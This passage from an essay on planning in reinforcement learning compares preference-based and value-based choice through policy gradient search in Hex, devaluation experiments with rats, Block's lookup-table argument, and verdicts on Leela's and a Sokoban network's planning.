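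Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues accept this limit in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prefer one policy to another if it is at least as likely to reach each possible result or a better one. In the example with chance, neither choice passes this test, because "left" is more likely to give at least an acceptable result and "right" is more likely to give the best one. Their framework leaves such pairs unranked. The alternative is to invent numerical rewards, as in a medical treatment study they mention that gave a patient's death a reward of −60.

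The learning method is a form of policy iteration. In each sampled state, it simulates what would follow each action under the current policy, ranks the actions by the results, and trains a new policy to reproduce the ranking. It then repeats the process with the new policy. The first version of the method derives its rankings from numerical rewards but trains the policy on the order of the actions.

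### Policy gradient search

These methods replace the values of outcomes with an order. The algorithm in *Policy Gradient Search* comes closer to planning-by-preference, because the search itself consists largely of adjusting action preferences. For Hex, it starts each game with a trained policy network and a trained value network, and makes a copy of the policy that it can change. Before each move it runs hundreds of simulations, as follows:

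1. It picks the first move with AlphaZero's PUCT rule, using the average result of earlier simulations that began with each move.
2. It samples every later move, for both players, from the copied policy.
3. It stops as soon as the sequence of moves differs from all earlier ones, and scores the final position with the value network on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. It applies the REINFORCE update to the copied policy, with that score in place of the return.

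If θ stands for the weights of the copied policy and s_L for the final position, the update is

θ ← θ + α V(s_L) Σ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the moves in the simulation. Moves that led to a good position become more probable in the next simulation, and moves that led to a bad one become less probable. (For the opponent's moves, good and bad swap places.) The program changes only the last part of the network, which cuts the cost of computing each update by a factor of more than 100.

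The counts and averages that Monte Carlo tree search stores help little if the program rarely sees the same position twice, as in games with many chance events. Policy gradient search stores nothing about individual positions beyond the first move. What it learns from one line of play changes the moves it tries in similar positions elsewhere.

With a step size α of zero, policy gradient search never changes its copied policy and becomes plain Monte Carlo search, so comparing the two shows the effect of adjusting the preferences. The researchers tested six Hex networks with 800 simulations per move. On average, plain Monte Carlo search was 204 Elo points stronger than the policy alone. Adjusting the preferences added another 65 points, and Monte Carlo tree search was about 20 points stronger still. Most ratings had margins of error of around 30 points, so the gap to tree search is uncertain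 for any single network. Policy gradient search also made better use of extra simulations than plain search did, at least up to the 1,600 they tried. An agent trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273.

This is planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, since the program uses the rules of Hex to improve a policy. But it still uses values, because it keeps average results for the first move and relies on a value network to evaluate the position where each simulation stops.

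A program could do without both by sampling the first move from the copied policy as well and playing each simulation to the end to see who wins. In the two-state problem, that amounts to running REINFORCE inside a model, with each simulated run changing the preferences just as a real one would. If all preferences started equal, the step size was 0.1 and every update equalled its average, the probability of "right" would reach 90% after about 40 simulated runs, and the system could then act for the first time. It would never store a value for a state or an action. Fox and Loewenstein would call each simulated return an estimate of an action value, but the program uses each return once and discards it. I think this is the clearest case of choosing by preference that is also planning. It would be noisy and slow in a large game, but those are practical faults.

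### What the preferences have to depend on

A stored policy and this value-free search can both come to prefer "right", but they differ in what that preference depends on when the system chooses. There are several candidates for what planning requires.

It is hard to see how a policy could plan without representing where its actions would lead. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that keeps its right hand on the wall, which will get it out of any maze whose walls all connect. In the discussion below the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, he calls the robot "at least somewhat goal-directed" even though it seems to have no model. It may be goal-directed, but nothing inside it represents where a turn would lead. Representing the future isn't enough for planning either, since a driver who follows a printed list of turns has a plan that somebody else made.

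**Comparing alternatives.** Taufeeque and colleagues define search as requiring a system to score several complete plans. This is too strict as a test of planning, because a planner that only has to reach a goal can stop at the first plan that works. It must still abandon partial plans that lead nowhere, so a reasonable minimum is that the system can drop a course of action, or favor it less, because of where it leads.

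A system must act on its comparison of predicted outcomes to count as planning. If AlphaZero ran 800 simulations and then played the network's first choice regardless, it would fail this requirement. So would a language model that settled on an answer and then wrote out reasoning that had no effect on it. To test for planning, researchers therefore have to find a predicted future inside the system, then alter that prediction and see whether the choice changes.

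An action preference can meet all three conditions without estimating reward. Before the system acts, the preference must rise or fall depending on where the system predicts the action will lead.

### When the payoffs change

Another possible requirement is that a planner respond to new payoffs without retraining. In the classic test, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected one group with a drug that made them ill, until that group refused the pellets. When the lever came back, no longer delivering pellets, that group pressed it less from the start. These rats had never felt ill after pressing the lever, so they seem to have combined two separate facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

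Adams repeated the test in 1982 with different amounts of practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing much as before, apparently out of habit.

In the two-state problem, the equivalent is to cut the reward for "up" from 5 to 1. With the new reward, lookahead values going right at 0.9 and going left at 2, so it switches to "left". The stored policy "S: right, T: up" still goes right and gets 1.1 less than lookahead on every run until somebody retrains it. The two would also choose differently if an action's consequences changed, for example if going right ended the task at once. Lookahead with an updated model would then go left, while the stored policy would go right and get no reward.

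The value-free search would also switch, but perhaps slowly. Suppose its starting policy goes right 99% of the time and always goes up from T. It would simulate "left" so rarely that, assuming average updates, it would need about 490 runs to bring the probability of "right" down to 50%. A poor prior can delay tree search in the same way.

The most serious objection to this test is that a policy could pass it without looking ahead. If the reward for "up" is part of the network's input, the best rule in S is to go right when that reward is above 2.22 and left otherwise. A network can learn this threshold like any other pattern. When the reward fell to 1, the network would switch to left at once, without retraining or simulating the future.

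The objection is correct, so passing the test doesn't prove that a system plans. How strongly a pass suggests planning depends on what the network saw in training. If it had only seen rewards between 3 and 5, going right would always have been correct, and it would have had no examples showing where to switch. A system that searches doesn't need such examples, so experimenters can test with rewards, or combinations of rewards and obstacles, that were absent from training. Each success makes a learned shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

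A network that took a description of any problem as input and returned a good policy for it would be planning by Sutton and Barto's definition, even if it did so in one pass. They define planning as using a model to produce a policy, and they set no minimum number of passes. A network that is only good at many goals is a weaker case of planning, because an observer may be able to recover a world model from its choices even if the network never uses one.

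Failing the test doesn't prove that a system isn't planning. Ordinary Stockfish still plays for checkmate in Horde, where White has no king, so it is planning for the wrong goal. A search can also fail because its leaf values are out of date. A depth-1 search that still gives T a value of 5 will calculate 4.5 for "right" and make the same mistake as the stored policy. AlphaZero would have this problem with any change beyond the end of its search. Responding to new payoffs is essential to goal-directed action as Dickinson and Pérez define it, but for planning in general it is useful evidence, not a requirement.

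### Block's lookup table

The tests with payoffs are tests of behaviour, and according to a well-known argument in philosophy, no such test can be enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. Whatever the other person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could answer as an intelligent person would, even though it only looks up its answers.

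*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes Shah's comparison of two noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) players that play identically. One searches to the end of the game before each move, and the other looks up its move in a table. The game has only about 5,500 positions, so anyone could build both players, and the table would fit easily on any computer.

With enough storage, a lookup table could imitate nearly every behavioural sign of planning. Its entries could list the payoffs along with the position, so that the table changed its move whenever the payoffs changed. The entries could also list the thinking time, with worse moves for shorter times, so that the table seemed to benefit from thinking longer. But it couldn't learn from a small amount of data, because somebody would have to fill in every entry first.

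*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Whatever its merits for intelligence, that reply is less persuasive for planning, because "planning" more plainly names a process. Someone who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as someone who works it out, but has not done the calculation. Similarly, whoever filled in the table for noughts and crosses had to plan, but the table only stores the result.

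Block's argument concerns what is possible in principle, but physical limits on storage make behavioural evidence quite useful in practice. In Sokoban, four boxes and four targets can be arranged on 64 open squares in more than 300 billion ways, before counting different wall layouts. Guez and colleagues trained their network on at most 900,000 levels, and it solved 99% of new ones. The network can't have stored the answers, so it must compute them somehow. Its behaviour doesn't settle whether that computation involves future states, which is why later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

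### Verdicts on five systems

The table applies the four definitions to five systems at the moment they choose an action. The last column gives a verdict based on the three conditions: whether the system represents consequences, can reject an action because of them, and acts on the result.

| System | Uses a model to improve a policy | Goal-directed | Behavioural signs | Direct optimisation | Planning? |
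| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | No | No, though it can imitate it | Can imitate all but fast learning | No | No |
| Cloned policy | No, though its teacher may have | No | Some generalisation, no use of extra time | No | No, unless lookahead has formed inside |
| Leela's policy network | Perhaps, in some tactical positions | Untested | Generalises, no use of extra time | Mostly not | Partly |
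| Recurrent Sokoban network | Yes, using part of a learned model | Responds to the layout, not to new rewards | All three | Disputed | Yes |
| Policy gradient search | Yes | Yes, if simulations reach the change | Gains from extra time | Yes | Yes |

A network that copies a planner's moves reproduces the results of planning, like the table for noughts and crosses, so by default it doesn't count as planning. There may be exceptions, since Leela's policy is trained to copy a search and researchers found signs of look-ahead in it. Guez and colleagues might count a near-perfect clone as a planner on its behaviour alone. The chess clones so far would not qualify, because they agree with Stockfish on only about 60% of moves and cannot make use of extra time.

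Leela's choice of moves counts only partly as planning. The network meets the conditions on consequences and causation in the tactical positions where its representation of a later move affects its choice of the first. There is less evidence that it compares one line of play with another, and nobody knows how often any of this happens in quiet positions.

Researchers who have studied the Sokoban network disagree about whether it searches. Bush and colleagues believe that it plans by applying a learned search to a learned, implicit model. The model is implicit because parts of the network's memory correspond to squares of the board, and the network can use those parts to mark future actions and predict their effects. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, but doubted that it searches. In their later study, they describe what it does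 as "planning-like".

The network counts as planning if search is treated as only one kind of planning. It weakens its internal representation of a route because of where the route leads, and the agent acts on the route that remains. The network has a value output, but this served as a baseline in training, and engineers could delete it without changing the agent's moves. Of the trained networks that researchers have examined closely, this one is the best example of planning by preference. It would still fail a test with new payoffs. If pushing a box onto a target began to lose the agent points, the network would keep doing it, because its input shows where the targets are but not what they are worth.

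Policy gradient search counts as planning, even though it changes weights by a standard learning rule. Sutton and Barto see little difference between learning and planning except that learning uses real experience and planning uses experience generated by a model. Policy gradient search uses simulated experience, and it does so before committing to a move. The published algorithm's value network and stored averages do not disqualify it as planning, but only a version without them would be planning-by-preference in the strict sense.

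### Planning as a matter of degree

Several of these verdicts are qualified, which suggests that "planning or not?" may be the wrong question. In the same forum discussion, Shah describes goal-directedness as a spectrum, but adds that several others see something closer to a threshold. Psychologists have similar doubts about their own division between goal-directed and habitual behavior. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* points out that researchers commonly define a habit only as the absence of goal-directed control.

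*Planning and preferences* (Lepauvre and Kiebel, 2026), a preliminary analysis, found that people mix planning with simple preferences. It reused data from 40 participants who accepted or rejected offers of one to four points. Accepting used one or two units of energy and rejecting restored one, so a greedy player soon ran out. The best-fitting model combined the optimal action values, which the researchers had calculated, with simple preferences such as accepting large offers. The action values influenced choices more when the preferences were weak, and people answered faster when the preferences were strong.

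The faster answers fit the idea that people plan when habit gives no clear guidance. But the analysis can't show that anyone simulated the future, because a participant with a well-trained policy and no foresight could also make choices that follow the optimal values.

If planning comes in degrees, systems can differ in how far ahead they look, how many alternatives they consider, how much comparing those alternatives affects their choice, and how wide a range of changes they can cope with. These differences don't fall on a single scale. For example, a one-step value lookup in chess considers every legal move but looks only one move ahead, while the Sokoban network plans dozens of steps ahead but follows only a few routes at once.

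The gradual view is especially plausible when we consider the number of simulations. A tree search that evaluates only the current position can choose only by its network's preferences, while one with 800 simulations is a clear case of planning, and no particular simulation in between marks where planning starts. More planning also doesn't always lead to a better choice. In the two-state problem, the AlphaZero-style search still chooses the wrong action after five simulations, when it has already looked ahead from both actions.

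Even if planning is a matter of degree, some systems do none. Picking a move from the noughts-and-crosses table involves no planning. The robot with its hand on the wall doesn't plan either, though it may rank above zero for goal-directedness. A system can also plan for some decisions and not for others, as the agent for Slay the Spire 2 does. Leela's network may likewise plan in some positions and not in others, without any rule for when to look ahead.
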